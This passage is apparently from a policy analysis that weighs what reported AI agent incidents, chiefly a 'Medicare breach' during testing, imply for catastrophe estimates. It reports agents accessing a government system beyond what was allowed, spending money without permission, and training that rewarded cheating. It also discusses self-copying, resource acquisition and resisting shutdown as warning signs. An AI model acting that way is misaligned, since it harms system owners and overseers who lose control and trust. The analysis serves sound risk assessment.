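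The question is therefore whether small and large failures would share a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tracing the chain of causes behind each incident, including how developers trained the agent and the conditions in which it worked. If the main cause of the Medicare breach was that the agent had internet access during a test, blocking that access largely solves the problem. If training had rewarded agents for finishing a task by any means, more capable agents might behave the same way with worse results. Forlini reports that Yoshua Bengio argues OpenAI's scoring programs probably did reward successful cheating. If so, agents would still tend to cheat after losing internet access.

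Sceptics can also point out that known incidents are rare. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Even if the company had 80 incidents, as California alleges, that would be fewer than one in ten million runs. But nobody knows how many incidents the review missed, and companies will run many more agents in future. If each run had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a disaster, ten billion runs a year would give a 1% chance of one each year.

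The incidents were also small, and engineers can learn from them. An industry that repairs the causes of each failure may become safer as its list of known failures grows, but only if companies find the failures and tell others about them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list graded by severity, draws mostly on public reports and may omit much worse cases that companies missed or kept to themselves.

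The sceptical forecasters described earlier said they would raise their estimate if testers found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Medicare breach involved none of these, so it does not meet their condition. An agent spending money without permission comes somewhat closer, but still falls far short of demonstrating all three abilities.

A modest increase in the estimate therefore seems reasonable for anyone who doubted that agents would act this way without being pushed. The exact size of the increase is hard to defend, because few people recorded beforehand how likely they thought such incidents were. To avoid this problem next time, the ministry could ask its experts now for the probability, on each view of *p*, that before the end of 2027 an agent will spend more than a day resisting its developer's attempts to stop it.

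Australia could respond without settling these questions because unauthorised access to a government system is a demonstrated harm. Faster reporting would help officials deal with the next breach even if there were no chance of a catastrophe.
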